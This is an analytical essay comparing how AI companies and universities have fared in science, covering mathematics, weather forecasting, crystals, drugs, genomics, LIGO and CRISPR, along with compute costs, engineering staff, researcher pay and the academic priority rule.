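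OpenAI's Euler run suggests that the obstacle was access rather than money. The run used nearly 100 agents for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. If they produced tokens at the same rate as 10,000 agents running for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, they produced roughly 740 million tokens, which would cost about $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The true figure could be several times higher, because the Navier–Stokes run may not have had 10,000 agents from the start. Even then, a well-funded professor could have afforded it if OpenAI had been selling the model.

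A professor working on Navier–Stokes would have lacked both the unreleased model and the money for 10,000 agents. It is still unclear whether the model was essential, because nobody has reported giving GPT-6 Astra the same problem with as many agents and as much human direction. The Riemann proof is even harder to judge, because Alpöge had an unreleased model but also knew enough number theory to tell it where to look.

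## In which other sciences do companies lead?

Proteins and mathematics are a poor sample for judging how widely companies lead, because they are the cases that first made people worry about industry labs. Companies have a more mixed record in weather forecasting, materials, drugs and genome sequencing, and they played only small parts in two of the biggest discoveries of the 2010s, gravitational waves and CRISPR gene editing.

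### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters traditionally estimate the current state of the atmosphere, then use a supercomputer to solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has long been the leader at this. It also produces ERA5, a free public record of past weather. To fill gaps in past observations, ECMWF ran a 2016 version of its physical model through the decades and corrected it with the observations from each 12-hour window. The result is an estimate of the weather everywhere on Earth for every hour since 1940.

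DeepMind trained a network on 39 years of this record (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). The network takes the weather at two times six hours apart, such as 6 a.m. and noon, and predicts the weather at 6 p.m. Training compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. To forecast ten days ahead, the network repeats this prediction step 40 times, using its own predictions as input. Small errors could build up this way, so later in training DeepMind had the network predict up to three days ahead before comparing its predictions with ERA5.

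GraphCast contains no equations of physics. It condenses each snapshot of the weather, about 236 million numbers, onto a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. Short and long links connect the points, so information can cross an ocean in a few steps.

DeepMind compared its weather model, GraphCast, with ECMWF's best single forecast, HRES, on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a quantity, a height and a forecast time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of them, and most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. GraphCast made a forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas HRES took about an hour on a supercomputer.

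But blurred forecasts tend to score better on squared error. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two cities, forecasting a half-strength storm in both gives the lowest expected error. Lam and colleagues blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that most improved its score, and GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the targets.

Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts, to show the range of what might happen. DeepMind's GenCast makes these forecasts with diffusion, the technique AlphaFold 3 uses. It predicts the weather in 12-hour steps and produces different forecasts from different random starting points. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared 50 such forecasts with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for 2019. They used a score that improves when an ensemble is close to the actual weather and worsens when it is too narrow or too wide. GenCast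 did better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

Several researchers objected that AI models did worse on extremes, when forecasts matter most. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat and wind more than physical models did. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, reply that such studies mostly compared a single physical forecast with AI forecasts that were in effect averages, which smooth out extremes. They instead compared ensembles that started from the same data, and scored them against the same reference. Between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, GenCast's successor.

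This is a good answer for heat, but it covers only one year and does not cover wind. Weather services also correct the physical model's output statistically before using it. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's overall temperature score was 25% better than the raw physical ensemble's, but only about 13% better than a corrected version's.

Compute doesn't explain much of DeepMind's win. Training GraphCast took 32 of Google's chips about four weeks, which would cost around $65,000 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Experiments along the way would have added to the cost. But earlier in 2022, in a paper he wrote alone, Ryan Keisler had used the same kind of network to come close to the physical models' accuracy at a coarser resolution.

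ECMWF had the data, computers and expertise, and it anticipated the rise of machine learning. It published a ten-year plan for the technology in 2021, according to its *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*. Much of the early work went into improving parts of the existing system, for example by correcting biases and checking the quality of observations. Newcomers had no physical model to protect and tried to replace the whole system.

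### Where the weather contest stands

ECMWF then caught up quickly. Its own AI system, AIFS, went into regular service on 25 February 2025, a little over two years after the GraphCast paper, and an ensemble version followed in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are typically 5% to 15% lower than those of ECMWF's physical model. In October 2025, ECMWF's technical advisers judged AIFS about as good as several other machine-learning systems. Google has upgraded its models since then, so the gap may have reopened.

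DeepMind still has a clear lead in hurricane forecasting. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September its track forecasts had beaten the official US ones by as much as 30% five days ahead. Its intensity forecasts only matched the official ones, and a method that combines several models did better. ECMWF's AI ensemble was less accurate on intensity than the historical average would have been. In August, ECMWF introduced a correction for its single AI forecast that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

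DeepMind predicted the path of Hurricane Isaias best when it hit Florida in October 2026, followed by the public AI ensembles from Europe and the United States, with the physical ensembles a distant third, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). The forecasting method therefore mattered more than whether a company or a government had built the model. Google is also giving up some of its lead by releasing WeatherNext as open source, which it announced in August in Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

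The companies still depend on ECMWF. Most AI forecasting systems train on ERA5 and start their forecasts from ECMWF's current estimate of the atmosphere, according to ECMWF. A change to its physical model can therefore make their forecasts less accurate. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF had to retrain AIFS with five months of trial data before it upgraded the physical model in May 2026, and that some errors in Arctic temperatures still rose by about 30%. The same upgrade led ECMWF to stop running outside developers' models in real time, according to *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026).

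This dependence may weaken. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI system, now running in real time, that makes forecasts directly from observations, without the physical model's estimate. Companies could build such systems too, but they would still need the observations, many of which come from public satellites and weather stations.

ECMWF, however, is a public institution rather than a university, with permanent staff, professional engineers and its own supercomputer. Its recovery shows what an institution with those resources can do, but it is little evidence of what a professor with six students could do.

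### New crystals

In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A program proposed new crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimated the energy of each. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation then checked the promising candidates, and the results became new training data. The initial training data came largely from the Materials Project, a public database run from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

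GNoME searched for stable crystals, meaning ones that would not release energy by breaking down into other compounds. All 2.2 million crystals it found passed this test against the compounds already known, but many would break down into others on the new list, leaving about 381,000.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined DeepMind's list of compounds and found little evidence of any that met the "trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many were minor variations on known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements that made them impractical for products. They also objected to the word "materials", because a compound becomes a material only when it has a useful function, and DeepMind had hardly tested for any.

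DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, by the paper's count). This is good evidence that the predictions are often right, but weaker evidence of discovery, because those scientists had made the crystals without GNoME's help. Both sides can be correct, since DeepMind claimed that the crystals were stable and the chemists wanted them to be useful.

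Even finding out whether a predicted crystal is new can be difficult. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of them was new. The predictions assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in many real crystals different elements share positions at random. Several of the "new" compounds were therefore probably known ones. The Berkeley laboratory was publicly funded, so this problem isn't limited to companies.

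### Drugs

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI both to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. It calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, 2026).

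The earlier evidence is promising but limited. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the highest-dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group only 17.

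Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a molecule worth developing, which it had by early 2021. It then needed five and a half years of safety studies and smaller trials to reach Phase 3. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would take ten or eleven years, and designing the molecule instantly would have saved only a year and a half. The main trials for this disease tend to follow each patient for about a year because the scarring usually worsens slowly, and more computing can't shorten that time.

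About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so AI could save much more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail. The results from one drug aren't enough to tell whether AI does this.

Companies lead in testing drugs, as they did long before AI, because they can pay for large trials and earn the money back through patents. DeepMind's lead in predicting protein structures is different because DeepMind was a newcomer that overtook the specialists within a few years.

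### The human genome

Genomics had a very similar race a generation ago. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter set up a company, Celera, to do it in three years.

Machines of the time could read only about 500 to 600 letters at a time. The public project first cut the genome into chunks of roughly 150,000 letters, worked out where each chunk belonged, and then broke up the chunks and read the pieces. Celera skipped the mapping and broke up the whole genome at once, then read about 27 million pieces and had a computer put them in order by finding overlaps. About half the genome consists of repeated sequences, so a piece may seem to fit in many places. Celera reduced this problem by reading both ends of longer fragments, which showed roughly how far apart two pieces should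 be.

The idea of whole-genome shotgun sequencing came from academia. James Weber and Gene Myers had proposed using it for the human genome in 1997, but the leaders of the public project thought it too risky. Myers then joined Celera. As in weather forecasting, the newcomer was more willing to try a method that would make the existing one unnecessary.

Celera did its sequencing in about nine months, from September 1999 to June 2000. The public project took ten years to reach the same point, but it produced most of its draft in about 15 months, after Celera's challenge led it to speed up. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

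Celera also used its rival's work. The public project posted new sequence online every day, and Celera cut this into about 16 million artificial pieces and added them to its own data. Celera's own data covered each letter of the genome about 5.1 times on average, and the public data added another 2.9, or more than a third of the total. Three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that the public data contributed even more than this share, because the artificial pieces overlapped so regularly that a computer could rebuild the public sequence from them, including much of its order.

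Celera's scientists rejected this, and later gave good evidence that their method worked. In *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, Istrail, Sutton and colleagues (2004) described a version of the genome built from Celera's own reads. It covered most of the genome well but did worse on long repeated stretches. Celera could therefore probably have produced a useful draft alone, though not as good a one. The public project went on to fill most of the gaps and finished in 2003, two years early.

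### Gravitational waves and CRISPR

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916. On 14 September 2015, the LIGO observatory in the United States directly detected one for the first time, from the merger of two black holes. LIGO sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long, and measures tiny differences between their lengths. At its peak, the wave changed those lengths by about one part in 10²¹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which is roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

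The goal of detecting gravitational waves was clear, but there were no data to learn from until somebody built the instrument. Rainer Weiss of MIT worked out the main sources of noise in 1972. The US National Science Foundation then spent about $1.1 billion over some forty years, and the first version of the LIGO detector ran from 2002 to 2010 without finding any waves. No company could expect to sell the result, and few would have kept paying after eight years without a detection. The discovery paper had about a thousand authors, so academics can organise very large teams when a funder commits to one goal for decades.

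DeepMind contributed to LIGO once the observatory was working. By then the company had a simulator, a number to minimise and a machine to test on. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind and LIGO scientists trained an AI controller that reduced the noise from steering one set of mirrors by a factor of 30 or more.

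CRISPR is almost the opposite case, because the work was cheap and nobody had defined the problem in advance. In 1987 researchers at Osaka University noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Francisco Mojica of the University of Alicante later found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and suggested that the sequences were part of an immune system. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed that one of the proteins involved, Cas9, would cut DNA at any chosen place when given a matching piece of RNA. Within months, academic groups had used it to edit human cells.

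Companies also worked on CRISPR and gene editing. Scientists at Danisco, a food company that wanted to protect its yogurt bacteria from viruses, worked with a Canadian university and in 2007 provided the first experimental proof that CRISPR gives bacteria immunity. Another company, Sangamo, was working directly on gene editing, and by 2005 it had used specially designed proteins to correct a gene in human cells. But each new target needed a new protein, which was slow and expensive to make. Sangamo had the right goal but lost its large lead to people who had been studying how bacteria fight viruses. CRISPR is a strong example of what industry labs miss when managers choose projects by their goals.

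### What the companies' wins have in common

In proteins, weather and mathematics, somebody had already stated the target precisely, the data were public, answers were easy to check, and computing was a large part of the remaining work. The table shows whether each of the eight cases met these four conditions.

| Case | Precise target? | Public data? | Cheap checking? | Compute the bottleneck? | Who led |
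|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes | Yes, against measured structures | Partly | DeepMind, then shared |
| Mathematics in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with Lean | Largely | AI companies |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Yes, within days | Partly | DeepMind, with ECMWF close behind |
| New crystals | For stability only | Yes | For stability only | Yes | DeepMind in predictions, nobody clearly in useful materials |
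| Drugs | Yes | Partly | No | No | Companies, through trials |
| Human genome | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, along with sequencing machines | A tie |
| Gravitational waves | Yes | No | No | No | Public observatory |
| CRISPR | No | Yes | Yes | No | Universities |

How easily results can be checked seems to matter a great deal. DeepMind could test millions of crystals for stability on a computer, and it led in finding stable ones. Finding out whether a crystal is useful takes laboratory work, and DeepMind has no clear lead there.

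Of the conditions, a large need for compute fits these cases least well. The genome race needed sequencing machines as well as computers, and training GraphCast took fairly little compute. It may be more accurate to say that companies lead when money can quickly remove the bottleneck. Celera could buy several hundred sequencing machines, but however much Insilico spends, it can't make a lung disease progress faster.

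RNA structure prediction is a useful test because it differs from protein structure prediction mainly in having little public data. The goal and the judging at the 2024 CASP contest were much the same for both, but AlphaFold 3 lost to a university group on RNA. Public data therefore look essential, at least for this kind of AI.

Drugs don't fit the pattern, since companies lead there even though checking is expensive and little compute is needed. The conditions predict where a newcomer with AI will overtake the specialists better than they predict where companies will lead for any reason. They also come from the same few cases they explain, so it is unsurprising that they fit those cases well. Hassabis uses a very similar list to choose DeepMind's problems, so companies may rarely win on problems that don't meet the conditions partly because they rarely try them.

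### Did mathematicians make themselves an easy target?

In *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics*, nescio13 (2026), a philosopher who moved into political theory, argues that mathematicians became "sitting ducks" by publishing official lists of important problems. Such lists show outsiders what a field values, so a company can learn that the Riemann hypothesis matters without years of training under the right professor. Philosophy has no agreed list, so nobody can win at it in the same way.

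*On the future of the PhD and organizing intelligence* (nescio13, 2026), written by the same author in November, extends this argument. It argues that universities let a small number of powerful supervisors and funders pick the next generation of winners, and that companies with much looser budgets outcompete them. The recent results may therefore reveal more about how universities organise human intelligence than about its limits. The essay calls the companies' way of organising research "evidently superior" and suggests that academics might develop knowledge in less legible ways, as the humanities do.

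Some mathematicians partly agree. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, regrets that her profession watched, "amused or even flattered", as a foundation put dollar prizes on a short list of problems. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) thinks that mathematicians blame AI companies for a mismatch that mathematicians themselves created by saying they value understanding while rewarding other things.

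The argument about lists explains which problems the companies chose better than it explains why they won. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous since 1859 and carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, but large, wealthy technology companies did not solve it until their models became good enough. Being on a list was also far from enough to get a problem solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the open problems it tried.

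The claim about organisation is weaker still. The essay concedes that AI companies also have steep hierarchies, that their budgets might explain the result, and that Lean may make mathematics a special case. Without Lean, checking would have taken much longer. Reviewers took about half a year to find the gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and he took about another year to fix it.

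Gualtieri (2026) argues in *Mathematics and the LLM* that mathematics is a flow of concepts between generations, along with the teaching that keeps it going, and not a stock of theorems. If he is right, the companies lead in the part of mathematics that is easiest to list. That part is still important, and mathematicians gave it their highest honours before any company was good at it.

Becoming less legible would also have a disadvantage. As nescio13 acknowledges, shared lists of problems helped mathematicians coordinate their work and govern themselves. Detecting gravitational waves was as legible a goal as any in science, which helped physicists keep public funding for forty years, and no company tried to detect them first.

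## How much do computing power, engineers and pay explain?

Companies seem to lead where money can quickly remove a bottleneck. In research that relies on AI, the money mainly pays for chips, engineers to run them, and researchers who might otherwise work at universities. Academic groups have less of all three, and the gap is widest in chips.

### Chips

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for one experiment. They could typically use four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for a few days at a time. Only 10% had access to Nvidia's H100, then the newest data-centre GPU, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for the university's machines, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines.

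The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so researchers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But a much larger source gives nearly the same figure. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the hardware reported in 13,921 papers from three leading language-research conferences. Among the 2025 papers with enough detail, the median paper's largest setup had the theoretical speed of four A100s, the most common chip in those papers. The Baker and Zhang groups also used about four GPUs for the 2020 protein contest, though chips have become much faster since.

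At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimate could be off by half a million in either direction, and roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving customers. But even if 5,000 researchers had shared the other half equally, each would have had the equivalent of about 170 H100s. Four A100s have only slightly more nominal computing power than one H100.

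The gap is probably still growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts combined spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on long-lived assets such as data centres at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. The yearly figure is about six times what American universities spent on all research and development in fiscal 2024. Much of the new capacity will serve customers, but a company with that much can quickly divert some of it to a scientific problem. OpenAI, for example, started its Navier–Stokes effort within about a day of hearing a rumour.

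Companies also use most of their research compute to find out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final training also took a small share at two Chinese companies, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. For AlphaFold 2, too, the experiments behind the design were much harder for academics to afford than the final training.

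### Do more chips produce better research?

Published papers that use more computing power tend to be only slightly more influential. Chen and colleagues examined the 20% of papers each year that used the most powerful hardware. Between 2020 and 2023, these papers accounted for 84% to 90% of reported computing capability but only 27% to 32% of citations. If hardware made no difference, they would have received about 20% of citations. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, the researchers found that tenfold greater capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile.

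*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models. More computing power was again associated with more citations, but the study found no strong correlation between computing power and whether the research was academic or industrial.

Little can be learned from either result about the most expensive work, because companies publish less and less of it. Conference papers mostly allow a comparison between work done with four chips and work done with forty, and the advantage of having 100,000 may be quite different.

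AI researchers have rated talent as more important to their projects than computing power. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 American AI researchers. 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing. Academics also reported using about as many GPU-hours on their largest projects as industry researchers did, although the academics' chips may have been slower.

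This is decent evidence that a lack of chips did not hold back most academic AI research in 2022. But the survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out, and researchers tend to choose projects that suit the machines they have, so a professor who never considers training a large model won't report having abandoned one for lack of chips. The respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough.

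### The price of Navier–Stokes

For the largest projects, the cost is far beyond an ordinary grant. OpenAI reported that its agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried in September 2026. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion tokens:

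130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million

The National Science Foundation's 2026 call for mathematics proposals implies an average grant of $333,000 to $500,000 over three to five years, according to Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants. Such a grant typically pays for a month of the professor's summer salary, a graduate student and some travel. The Navier–Stokes run would have cost as much as 13 to 20 such grants. Grants have also become harder to win, with the foundation's overall success rate falling from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026).

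The cost of the run is unknown. OpenAI used an unreleased model, which may have cost more or less to run than GPT-6 Astra, and the public price is what OpenAI charges customers, not what it spends to run a model. The $6.5 million figure also excludes the cost of the text the agents read and of training the model. It fits the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned. A government could easily have paid that much, which is about 3% of the foundation's $200 million mathematics call, but outsiders could not have bought access to the model in September at any price.

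OpenAI's everyday use of AI would also strain a grant. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If a mathematician spent an entire $400,000 grant on AI, it would last 667 working days, or a little over two and a half years, at $600 a day, and less than three months at $7,000. Mink points out that these figures measure how much AI OpenAI uses, and nobody has measured how much extra research it gets in return.

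### What research engineers do

A research engineer turns an idea into software that runs reliably on many chips. The work includes preparing data, splitting models across machines, finding out why runs fail and speeding up experiments so the team can run more.

Good engineering can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100 chips with ordinary settings. They then tried faster code for common operations and several ways to save memory, such as having each chip store part of the model instead of a full copy, or discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later. The memory-saving methods take extra time, but the freed memory sometimes lets a chip process more examples at once, which can more than make up for the delay.

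The best combination cut the time to 18 days without changing how the model learns, which had the same effect as more than doubling the number of chips. Across the Pythia models, the average gain was even larger, a factor of 4.3. But finding the best settings meant testing nearly 3,000 configurations, which few students would do for a single paper.

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi argued that much of DeepMind's success in 2018 probably came from scaling up the training of its network, which he saw as mainly a software problem. He thought universities didn't need to match Google but had too few engineers even to support their own research properly.

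The quality of AlphaFold's distance predictions supports his view. But Baker's group overtook that version of AlphaFold with a smaller network before the next contest, so the shortage of engineers probably slowed academics down rather than stopping them.

Grants are a poor way to hire engineers. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, an assumed figure, one would use up a $400,000 grant in under three years and leave nothing for students. The lab would then need another grant to keep the engineer. Low university pay also makes recruitment harder. Academic AI researchers, including students with university jobs, earned an average of $87,000 in 2021.

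Students and postdocs therefore do much of the engineering, and they leave after a few years, often just as they become good at it. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) notes that academic software often stops working when its developers move on or the funding ends. It suggests that universities hire engineers who work directly with researchers to improve their code.

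AI agents may ease this shortage. Mink reports that OpenAI's agents increasingly monitor research runs and diagnose problems, although people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. At $600 a day, an agent costs about $150,000 per working year, the same as the assumed engineer. A professor can buy agents for a month without offering anyone a long-term job. But companies get the newest models first and can afford to run many more agents.

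### Who leaves universities, and for how much?

The best evidence on pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. It linked their papers to confidential Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings. Earlier studies mostly followed researchers through their papers, so they could not track people who stopped publishing.

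A name and an employer are often not enough to identify one person, so the team listed people with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the institution named on the paper. It then checked which of them had worked there within two years of publication. This identified the author in 63% of cases.

The share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any job outside universities and colleges, including hospital jobs, and some people count as AI researchers because of a single paper. So many of the 68% probably don't work in industry labs. People in industry wrote only 32% of AI papers at the end of the period, up from 27%.

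The 68% covers researchers of all ages and is easy to confuse with the often-quoted figure that about 70% of new AI PhDs take their first jobs at companies. Industry's share of new PhDs can change faster than its share of all researchers, because each year's graduates are a small part of the total. If 480 of 1,000 researchers work in industry and 70 of 100 new PhDs then join companies, industry's share of all researchers rises only from 48% to 50%.

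Top pay for AI researchers has risen much faster in industry than at universities. The threshold for the top 1% of earners in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the threshold at universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two grew fivefold, compared with 75% for scientists in all fields, so pay explains departures much better in AI than in the rest of science. The true gap is probably wider, because the earnings data leave out unexercised stock options and any gains on shares that employees own.

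Average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, but professors' pay did not fall that much. The average fell partly because the field grew quickly and students and part-time teachers became a larger share of the sample.

The people who leave are mostly young. Between 2010 and 2021, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left in a given year rose from about 4.4% to 6.6%. Some will have been students who finished their PhDs and never planned to stay. After 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, young researchers became much more likely to join companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, while moves to other companies didn't increase.

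Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with people who stayed put. Three years later, those who had left were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison. They were also getting 530% more patents and earning 63% more, whereas scientists in general gained only 23% in pay from such a move.

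The rise in patents is less dramatic than it sounds because few academics patent anything. The chance of getting a patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. The fall in papers doesn't prove that people did less research, since companies keep much of their research private. People who choose industry may already want to do more applied work, although the two groups' output followed similar trends before the move.

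Companies also seem to recruit researchers soon after their work gains academic recognition. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected, and found that acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by two to six percentage points. They estimate that moves to top companies reduce the public literature by about 1,000 AI papers a year, and another 2,000 in the rest of computer science.

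Universities can't pay many people these salaries. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that they shouldn't try, because science needs conditions in which researchers at every level can do well, and bidding for a few stars would increase inequality within universities.

### Does talent follow compute?

Some researchers choose jobs for access to chips. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026) describes job candidates asking universities about their computing facilities, and universities struggling to answer. The magazine serves people who run university technology, so it has some interest in making the problem sound urgent, but it is sensible for candidates to ask.

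But in the best-known move from a university to industry, Google already had the computers and needed people who knew how to use them. It created its AI team, Google Brain, in 2011 and trained networks on about 16,000 processors. The breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012 from Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, who trained their network on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their start-up the next year, and all three went to work there.

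Compute and talent also make each other more valuable, which helps explain the salaries. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in a year, a researcher who makes it 1% more efficient is worth $500 million to the company. The same discovery would save an academic group with four chips almost nothing. A company with huge data centres can therefore justify paying a good researcher far more than a university can, even if both value science equally.

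Once labs have a lot of chips, adding more doesn't reliably attract people or produce results. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind used about a third more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic the following June. Meta's main AI lab had the equivalent of about a million H100s. Yet the biggest mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and a professor working with an Anthropic employee, and none came from DeepMind or Meta. The chip estimates are uncertain and the labs' shares may have changed during 2026, but a shortage of money can't explain why Google and Meta produced none of these results.

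The drug companies show even more clearly that money is not enough. According to AlQuraishi, some had private collections of protein structures that rivalled or exceeded the public archive for certain protein families. He says they neglected structure prediction because they were in the habit of funding research only when it served a particular drug project.

Some successes were cheap, including Ryan Keisler's weather model, CRISPR and Buckmaster's September result on the Euler equations. In weather and CRISPR, trying an idea cost fairly little. Buckmaster could build on years of published work, and his tools were cheap because companies had already spent billions of dollars developing them.

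Money seems to matter most when nobody yet knows what will work and each attempt is expensive, as with AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Four GPUs are often enough to test an idea or build on someone else's, but a group that waits a month for each result can't try many ideas before a student graduates.

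## How do tenure, grants and publication shape what academics attempt?

A professor with plenty of chips and engineers would still have to decide which problems to attempt and when to tell rivals about progress, and academic careers reward some of these choices much more than others. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi called DeepMind's 2018 win a "serious indictment of academic science" and partly blamed the way academics compete with one another.

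### Credit for being first

The priority rule credits whoever publishes a finding first. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists defend this credit fiercely because they give up ownership of their findings when they publish and get only recognition in return. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) recounts that Charles Darwin was distraught when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript that closely resembled his own unpublished *On the Origin of Species*.

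In 1994 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David examined whether the rule makes economic sense. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Toward a new economics of science*, they started from the fact that outsiders can hardly monitor scientific work. A funder who sees a year without results can't easily tell bad luck from laziness. But anyone can see a published result, so rewarding whoever publishes first avoids the problem. The reward also roughly matches what society gains, because a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little.

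The rule speeds up the release of finished results because an unpublished result earns no credit, and a rival could publish it first. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the rule as "an incentive scheme for disclosure". Companies developing technology have the opposite incentive, since they can often earn more by keeping a result secret.

Before a result is finished, though, the priority rule discourages sharing. An unfinished method earns little credit, and showing it to a rival may help the rival finish first. The public benefits either way, but the researchers' careers depend on who finishes first.

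Scientists who lose a race to publish are penalized, but they do not lose all the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied races to publish the same protein structure and found that the losing teams received 21% fewer citations. An earlier version of the paper (Hill and Stein, 2023) reported that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

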